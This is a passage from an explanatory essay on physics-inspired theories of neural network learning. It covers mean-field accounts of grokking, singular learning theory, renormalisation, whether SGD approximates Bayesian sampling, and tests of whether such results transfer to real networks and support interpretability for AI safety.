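Rubin and colleagues then applied the same steps to addition modulo a prime P. Each number is encoded as P inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, and each neuron squares its total input. In the kernel limit, two sums look similar only if they share a number in the same position. Training on 3 + 5 therefore gives the network some information about 3 + 6 but none about 4 + 4, even though 4 + 4 has the same answer. The kernel gives equal weight to (P − 1)² independent patterns, although the correct answers use only P − 1 of them, so learning the answers takes about P² examples, which is the whole addition table.

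The task looks the same if one moves either number around the clock and shifts the answer to match. This symmetry makes waves the natural way to describe a neuron's weights, and the action splits into a separate part for each frequency. Let Φ be the squared strength of a wave in a neuron's weights for the first number, and Ψ the same for the second. That frequency's part of the action is P times

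½(Φ + Ψ) − u·a²·Φ·Ψ + a penalty on very large weights,

where a is the fraction of the target still to be learned and u rises as the noise falls. The reward is a product, so a neuron gains only if it carries the same frequency for both numbers. The trigonometric algorithm needs exactly this, because multiplying two waves of the same frequency gives one wave that depends on the sum of the numbers and another that depends on their difference.

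If the two strengths are equal, this expression becomes, in suitable units,

x − g·x² + x³,

where x is the strength of the wave and g is proportional to u·a². Suppose the number multiplying it is 100. At g = 1.9 there are two minima, one at x = 0 and one near x = 0.9. The second is 0.09 higher, which makes a neuron about 8,000 times less likely to be there, if we ignore the widths of the minima. At g = 2 the minima are level. At g = 2.1 the one with the wave is lower by 0.11, and a neuron is about 60,000 times more likely to be there. The strength of the wave jumps from 0 to about 1 without passing through the values between, which is what makes the transition first-order.

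As neurons learn waves, the error a falls and so does g, which keeps the two minima equally deep for a while. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculated that the mixture begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The remaining error falls by 30 per cent over that interval. They interpret this as grokking, although the calculation assumes that the network trains on the complete addition table, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to.

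Rubin and colleagues added the penalty on very large weights, which supplies the x³ term, because the reward would otherwise make the weights grow without limit. They chose a form that acts on each frequency separately, which keeps the algebra simple but affects the result. Taken literally, the action lets one neuron carry several frequencies, and below the mixed range of noise nearly every neuron would carry nearly all of them. In the solution Andrey Gromov published earlier in 2023, each neuron carries a single frequency. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with a more natural penalty. Still, this version of the theory doesn't settle how many frequencies a neuron carries, which anyone trying to read the circuit would want to know.

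The evidence for modular addition is also less direct than for the cubic task. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically and noted that the predicted waves match those in Gromov's solution. They ran their sampling experiments only on the cubic task.

### A free energy without a singularity

Vaintrob cites the modular-addition calculation as a case that singular learning theory gets wrong. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that each neuron's weights are, to a first approximation, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The output is nearly correct because so many draws average out. The leading term of the network's free energy is N times an integral over the distribution of a neuron's weights, where N is the number of neurons, just as the free energy of N independent gas molecules is N times that of one molecule. This integral need not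 be rational, whereas an exact λ always is. It also does not come from a small region around any one setting of the weights.

This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which keeps the network fixed while the amount of data goes to infinity. The mean-field limit enlarges the network and the addition table together while lowering the noise. For a fixed network, the singularity must eventually dominate as the data grows, but Vaintrob expects the mean-field description to hold until the number of samples is exponential in the number of neurons.

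His account is an interpretation of the paper, since Rubin and colleagues don't calculate λ̂. He also writes that experiments verify the prediction about the neurons' weights, which is true for the cubic task but not for modular addition. Cullen and colleagues found that λ̂ grows linearly with width, but this doesn't decide between a fixed contribution from each neuron and their own formula for exact solutions, because it fits both.

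### What renormalisation does

Mean-field theory replaces a neuron's surroundings with an average in a single step, whereas renormalisation removes detail a little at a time and tracks how the description changes. Each renormalisation step consists of coarse-graining, which combines or sums over the finest details, and rescaling, which restores the original units to make the descriptions before and after comparable.

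A list of independent random numbers is enough to show the idea. Replace each neighbouring pair by its sum divided by √2, and repeat.

| Property of the numbers | Effect of one step | After ten steps | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | × 1.41 | × 32 | Relevant |
| Variance | unchanged | unchanged | Marginal |
| Skewness | × 0.71 | × 0.03 | Irrelevant |
| Excess kurtosis | × 0.5 | × 0.001 | Irrelevant |

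The distribution soon looks normal, whatever it was originally, and only its mean and variance still matter. A quantity is called "irrelevant" if it shrinks at every step, so one can predict how little it will matter at a coarser scale. The cutoff is the finest scale that the description still includes.

As in this example, the output of a network in the infinite-width limit is a sum of many independent terms, and its excess kurtosis falls as 1/N. Ringel and colleagues show that the first correction to the kernel limit comes from this excess kurtosis. Feature learning can therefore begin with a quantity that is irrelevant in a random network.

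In models with interacting parts, the interactions change too. Hohm describes the general step, which is to sum the Boltzmann probabilities over the variables one wants to ignore. This leaves a Boltzmann distribution for the rest, with a new energy function. For a chain of magnetic spins in which each spin interacts with its neighbours, summing over every second spin leaves a shorter chain with a weaker interaction. If the interaction strength starts at 1, repeating the step gives 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so the remaining spins become almost independent.

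### Scale-aware interpretability

Interpretability methods already remove detail. A sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary might find one feature for scientists, while a larger dictionary might split it into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others. The researcher picks the dictionary size, and nothing ensures that it matches a level of detail the network uses. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, 2026) proposes borrowing renormalisation from physics to solve this problem.

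Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the cutoff that a network acquires in training from the one that an analyst imposes. A network with limited data and capacity learns structure only down to some level of detail, and an analyst who looks for finer features will find noise. Stopping at a coarser level requires knowing that the omitted details don't matter. Greenspan and colleagues want tools that find the network's natural scales, determine which features are relevant at each, and guarantee a bound on the effect of everything left out, or at least warn when no such bound holds.

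A worst-case guarantee is much harder to obtain than an average-case one. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 details, each of which can shift the output by 0.001 in either direction. If they vary independently, their combined effect is usually about 0.03, but if they all shift the output in the same direction, it is 1. The adversary that defeated the parameter decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model exploited such combinations. A renormalisation scheme would have to rule them out or identify the inputs on which they occur.

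The most useful part of the analogy may be that renormalisation doesn't require a clean gap between important and unimportant details. The curvatures of Pythia-1B and the singular values of weight matrices have no such gap, so any cutoff is arbitrary. Physicists developed renormalisation for systems with structure at every scale, where they track how the discarded details change the remaining description.

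Physicists applying renormalisation usually know which scale to use. They can order the parts of a magnet by distance and the particles in a collision by momentum, and nearby parts interact most. A language model has several candidate scales, such as the length of text a feature depends on or the eigenvalues of a kernel, and these may order features differently. Greenspan and colleagues consider diffusion models one of the clearest cases of renormalisation-like behaviour, because these models generate images by removing noise in stages and the noise level supplies a scale, but they describe the parallel as incomplete even there. They deliberately commit to no single scheme and treat the right scale as something to discover. Their proposal therefore doesn't yet contain a guarantee that researchers could test on a particular model.

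### Do networks already renormalise their data?

An older and much stronger claim is that deep networks already perform renormalisation, with each layer giving a coarser description than the one before. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (Gong and Xia, 2026) traces the first concrete version of this claim to a mapping between renormalisation and restricted Boltzmann machines, networks in which a layer of hidden neurons helps model the distribution of a layer of visible ones.

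The direction of the mapping between renormalisation and neural networks is a difficulty. Renormalisation sums over the fine details and keeps the coarse variables. As Hohm explains, training a restricted Boltzmann machine involves summing over the hidden neurons and keeping the visible ones, which hold the data. If the hidden neurons are supposed to be the coarse description, this sum removes the variables that renormalisation would keep.

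Renormalisation and classification also differ in purpose, since renormalisation preserves the large-scale behaviour of a system and a classifier preserves whatever predicts the label. For example, if a network must report whether an image has an odd or even number of black pixels, blurring the image destroys the information the network needs, because changing any single pixel changes the answer. Any network that discards information simplifies its input in some sense, but the comparison with physics is informative only if the network discards fine detail in particular.

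Gong and Xia prove a version of the claim that concerns training instead of layers. They treat the activity in the last layer before the output as a physical system with its own parameters. As training reaches its optimum, these parameters approach the fixed point that renormalisation would reach from the input data. In an earlier paper, they had proved the same result for the chain of spins, where the fixed point is an interaction strength of zero.

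The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the probability of a data point depends only on its distance from the origin, so the data contain nothing like edges, words or neighbouring pixels. It also assumes that training leaves certain correlations in the network's output unchanged, because the renormalisation equations require this, but whether a network obeys those equations is the question at issue. The proof is for training by simulated annealing, a form of noisy descent in which the noise gradually fades, although Gong and Xia say that it extends to stochastic gradient descent.

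Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem compares only final values, which two procedures can reach through different intermediate steps. The spin chain is an especially weak test because any process that makes the outputs independent also gives an interaction strength of zero. A more informative test would be to train a network on data from a system whose renormalisation is known, such as a two-dimensional magnet near its phase transition, and check whether successive layers follow the predicted sequence of interaction strengths.

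### One network or a population

Ringel and colleagues explain why we may not be able to find a simple theory of one trained network. If a linear equation described a trained transformer, the transformer would be no more powerful than a linear model, and linear models have never performed nearly as well. Physicists face the same problem with hard logic puzzles. By averaging over many puzzles, they can predict the ratio of constraints to variables at which typical large ones become easy to solve, but this doesn't solve any particular puzzle.

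Mean-field theory does a little better than that, because a single wide network already contains a population of neurons. If the theory predicts that 5 per cent of neurons have specialised, one can check whether a single network with 700 neurons has about 35 specialised ones, give or take six. The theory can't predict which neurons will specialise or what ablating one would do.

Researchers had found the algorithm that networks use for modular addition before anyone derived it. The theory offers an explanation of why a neuron should carry the same frequency for both numbers and why the waves appear suddenly. For the cubic task, it gave a quantitative prediction that sampling confirmed. Neither renormalisation account has yet produced a comparable prediction about a trained network. Rubin and colleagues also suggest a measurement for networks that nobody has solved. Before a transition, a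 few neurons should begin to stand out along the kernel's strongest directions, so tracking these outliers during training might show that the network is close to grokking.

In both examples, however, the researchers already knew which quantities to measure. They measured neurons along the hidden direction because they had written the target themselves, and they used waves because of the symmetry of modular addition. A language model's training text provides neither a known target nor a known symmetry. A mean-field theorist would first need a good guess about which few quantities matter, much as a circuit researcher needs a good guess about which circuit to look for.

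## How can one judge whether a physics result transfers to real networks?

Theorists derive most physics results for idealised networks, such as ones that are infinitely wide, have an exact symmetry or have weights sampled from a Bayesian posterior. Real networks are finite, many of their symmetries are only approximate, and they learn by gradient descent. Researchers can test how much these differences matter by relaxing the assumptions one at a time. They can also check whether the result adds anything to simpler methods.

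### Relaxing the assumptions

An easy first test is to change the activation function. A result passes if networks with ReLU, GELU and tanh agree to within the variation between training runs. The two-neuron network's λ fails this test because it changes from 1/2 with ReLU to 2 with GELU. The networks should have about the same loss, because a worse fit can also change the geometry.

An approximate symmetry is close enough if applying it to a trained network's weights barely raises the loss. Raising the loss by δ per sample multiplies the posterior density at those weights by exp(−nβδ), so the symmetry is effectively exact when δ is well below 1/(nβ). That threshold is 0.03 per token for the Pythia estimates, which use nβ = 30, and 0.000014 for the deep linear networks, which use about 72,000. A transformation that raises the loss by 0.001 therefore counts as a symmetry in the Pythia estimates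 but would not in the linear ones.

An effect can also persist without the symmetry that first explained it. Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* compares singularities to symmetries in the physics of materials. Physicists discovered symmetry-breaking phase transitions in models with exact symmetry, but the same behaviour occurs in a huge class of systems without it. One could test whether a network effect needs exact symmetry by using the earlier function xΦ(tx), which turns from GELU into ReLU as t grows. The effect needs the exact symmetry if it disappears at every finite t, but not if it only weakens gradually as t falls from 100 to 1.

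An effect can pass this test without being caused by a singularity. Vaintrob points out that deep networks can learn to remove errors from their own activity. A solution far from any singularity can then have a loss so low that no realistic amount of data would distinguish it from a singular one.

A result about a limit transfers if the quantity it describes has nearly stopped changing at realistic sizes. Suppose a measurement gives 1.30 at a width of 500 neurons and 1.20 at 1,000. If the error falls as one over the width, the limit is 1.10, and a network with 10,000 neurons should be within 0.01 of it. If that assumption is right, a third measurement at 2,000 neurons should give 1.15. The estimate for the cross converges too slowly to pass this kind of test.

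The ratio of a network's width to the amount of training data matters, as well as the size of each. Making both ten times as large brings the network no closer to the kernel limit.

### Does gradient training sample from the posterior?

Singular learning theory and the mean-field calculations describe a Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. How much this difference matters depends on the claim. λ̂ and susceptibilities describe the region around the trained weights, however training reached them. But an explanation of why training reached those weights holds only if gradient training favours the same solutions as the posterior.

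The two procedures do look similar. Each SGD step follows the gradient of the loss plus some noise, because every batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. Suppose the noise in a single example's gradient had variance σ² in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. With a small learning rate η and batches of B examples, SGD would then draw settings from the Boltzmann distribution exp(−tL(w)), with

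t = 2B/(ησ²).

Here t corresponds to nβ. For batch size B = 100, learning rate η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, t is 2,000. Doubling the learning rate doubles the temperature, and doubling the batch size halves it.

Cullen and colleagues use an argument of this kind to treat SGD as a sampler. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that this argument requires noise that is the same in every direction and does not change during training. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own theory, which assumes independent Gaussian noise, whereas the noise from real batches is more structured.

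The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how much the structure of the noise can matter. For one example (x, y) with error r = y − abx, an SGD step on the squared error adds δb to a and δa to b, where δ = 2ηrx. Expanding the squares gives an exact rule for each step:

a² − b² becomes (1 − δ²)·(a² − b²).

If every label is zero, the errors vanish as the network learns, so δ goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing. With small steps, a run that starts at a = 2 and b = 1 ends near a = 1.7 and b = 0 and stays there. Noise in the labels keeps the errors from vanishing. With x = ±1, noise of variance one and η = 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 1,700 steps, and the run drifts towards the centre of the cross.

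As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at the centre with or without label noise. SGD in this network therefore ends up where the posterior does only if the labels are noisy, and we can't determine from λ whether they are.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate a posterior if the learning rate, batch size and gradient rescaling are suitable. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker point out in *Almost Bayesian* (2025) that this analysis requires a bowl-shaped minimum. It therefore does not cover the degenerate minima that singular learning theory was developed to study.

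Experiments on which functions SGD and Bayesian sampling find are more encouraging. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) trained small networks on Boolean functions with Adam and another variant of SGD. It compared how often training found each solution to that solution's probability under approximate Bayesian inference, and also discussed possible evidence that SGD sometimes diverges from Bayesian sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) made the comparison across a range of architectures and datasets. The two probabilities correlated remarkably well, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

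These experiments are weaker evidence about circuits than about behaviour. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks that learn no features. They also compared functions, and two networks can compute the same function with different internal structures.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared internal structure. They derived an exact formula for the toy model's loss and found that regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Their theory indicates that the polygons' learning coefficients determine when the posterior moves from one polygon to another as the sample grows. The same polygons influenced the SGD runs, which moved from simple arrangements with high loss to complex ones with low loss. This is good evidence that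 the Bayesian posterior and SGD visit the same solutions, at least in a model this small, but it doesn't show that they do so at corresponding times.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker account for degenerate minima by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which a particle spends much of its time stuck in pores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time, or t^α with α = 1/2. They measured an α between 0.32 and 0.49 for three small language models and at most 0.004 for three image classifiers. According to their theory, SGD settles within each region into a version of the posterior at a different temperature, which depends on λ and reflects how easily SGD can move there.

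They tested this by training many identical small networks on a toy classification problem. They approximated the posterior with SGLD and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After the predicted temperature correction, the two distributions were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.009.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction contains an adjustable length scale, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose its value by checking how well the distributions matched at different scales. Their test of λ's role in the diffusion is weaker still. In the theory, a quantity called the spectral dimension can't exceed λ, but they estimate the spectral dimension as 2λα. The inequality therefore holds whenever α is at most 1/2, even if every λ̂ is ten times too large.

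The theory also doesn't cover the Adam optimizer. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy. Its predictions agree with the results of training with Adam, but only when the runs that got stuck at worse minima are discarded.

The reason is the order of two limits. The posterior describes the result of running forever at a fixed noise level and only then lowering the noise to zero. With any noise, a run in the worse of two basins eventually crosses the ridge between them. Training without noise takes the limits in the opposite order, so the run stays in the worse basin. The share of runs that must be discarded matters as much as the agreement among the rest, because the developer of a large model usually has only one run.

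A stricter test would set the temperature in advance from the learning rate and batch size, include every run, and compare the share of runs that end at each solution with that solution's posterior probability. The theory passes if the two match and the shares shift as predicted when the batch size changes, but fails if the starting weights determine where runs end.

Retraining is a more direct test of predictions about changed data. The formula for susceptibilities assumes a posterior, but reward models retrained in the ordinary way still became less biased towards style, as intended. Vaintrob, who rejects the usual account of singularities, thinks there is much evidence that phenomena of Bayesian learning occur under SGD.

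### Does the result add anything?

A measurement from physics may correlate with what a network learns only because both change during training. Across the components of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.59 between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect during training. The correlation fell to 0.15 after they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. A result passes the baseline test if a clear relationship remains after such controls and a further control for curvature. λ̂ failed this test in Pythia-1B.

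An untrained network is another useful baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

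Before training, for example, a linear function of Pythia-1B's activity already predicted the nesting depth of brackets well (R² = 0.864), so that result is not evidence of learning. The R² for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, however, rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training. Researchers could likewise compute a response matrix for an untrained network and check whether the same clusters appear.

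Agreement with interventions is harder to judge, because the effect of an ablation also depends on the researcher's choices of what replaces the component's output, which components to ablate together and which output to score. Before concluding that a geometric measure has failed, a researcher should repeat the comparison with different replacements and with groups of components. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what computation in a network is. If so, a mismatch could mean that researchers drew the circuit's boundary in the wrong place.

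The last test is whether the theory made a prediction that could have failed, before anyone measured the result. For example, Ji and colleagues predicted that the joint λ̂ of the eight first-layer heads would be no larger than the sum of the heads' separate estimates, and it was 5.8 per cent smaller. But this inequality holds for every quadratic loss, and the loss was already known to be nearly quadratic in that region. The result therefore confirms that the measurements are consistent but is little evidence for or against singular learning theory. In the Arrhenius experiments on grokking, it was unclear which sign of the slope would have counted against the hypothesis. Writing down the expected sign and size beforehand would avoid both problems.

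### Six results

The table applies the tests to results from earlier sections. "Open" means the evidence is inconclusive, and a dash means the result doesn't rely on the assumption.

| Result | Activation | Symmetry | Limits | Optimiser | Baseline | Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact λ measures a trained network's complexity | Fails | Fails | Partly | Open | Open | Fails | Open |
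| λ̂ marks stages in a small transformer | – | – | Open | Passes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| λ̂ ranks the components of Pythia-1B | – | – | Passes | Passes | Fails | Partly | Partly |
| Patterning reduces style bias in reward models | – | – | Fails | Passes | Partly | Passes | Passes |
| The interaction basis simplifies a network | Partly | Partly | – | Passes | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Mean-field theory predicts when networks learn a cubic feature | Open | – | Passes | Open | Passes | Open | Passes |

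Patterning worked in practice, but the change to the data exceeded the limits of its linear formula. The mean-field prediction held, but it was tested only on networks that sample from the posterior. Training the same networks with Adam, without discarding any runs, would show whether the prediction holds for ordinary training.

### Practical tasks or advance confidence?

A result can pass most of these tests without being useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team argues that researchers should measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete problem on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model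 or reading its written reasoning.

Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They judged the autoencoders largely by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a network's activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much accuracy was enough or what it would make possible. Testing the autoencoders on tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

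The correlation between λ̂ and ablation could become a similar score. Raising it from 0.64 to 0.8 would be an improvement, but we still wouldn't know what the estimate is useful for.

Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it "verifiably works". A proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and checking it, so several of the tests above would count. But they hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Much of the evidence for the physics-inspired methods comes from such models. Removing bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model fits their standard much better.

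A proxy task shows that a method works on the models and situations tested. Resolution's founders want reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that good behaviour in controlled settings will continue in settings that developers can't control. Proxy tasks can't easily provide such reasons, and the founders think the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to provide them either. Theory might, either through a better understanding of how training data shape a network or through proofs that a training protocol becomes safe with enough time and data.

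They don't expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks. They hope to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring practice as close as possible to those assumptions, even if the assumptions never hold exactly. So one has to ask whether their guarantees transfer to real networks, just as one does for λ.

The founders also concede that singular learning theory isn't enough on its own. It could show when and how to influence a model's behaviour (the "knobs", in their words), but not what that behaviour should be (the "settings"). In the reward-model experiment, for example, susceptibilities showed which training pairs to reweight, but the researchers needed a benchmark to learn that the preference for elaborate style was a fault. Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors.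 Resolution describes its projects as bets that could all fail, and says that even its formal proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, so further experiments would always add confidence.

Critics of the pragmatic approach doubt that one can recognise important science by its early uses. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues reply that undirected research may well produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They still think interpretability has too much undirected research, and suggest reviewing exploratory projects after about two weeks. A theory that takes years to develop would have to survive many such reviews.

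Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the approach selects for work that scores well, whether or not it produces any understanding. This happens, it argues, because interpretability methods must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and have less overhead. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, warning that researchers can overfit to a proxy task and should keep asking how it might differ from the real goal.

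The two standards also call for different tests. Patterning fails the test of limits, but a practical tool doesn't need to pass it, because its users can measure whether it worked and try again if it didn't. A result meant to give confidence in advance has no such check, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. Before relying on a theorem for that kind of confidence, people would need evidence that its limits match the network and that ordinary training behaves as the theorem assumes.
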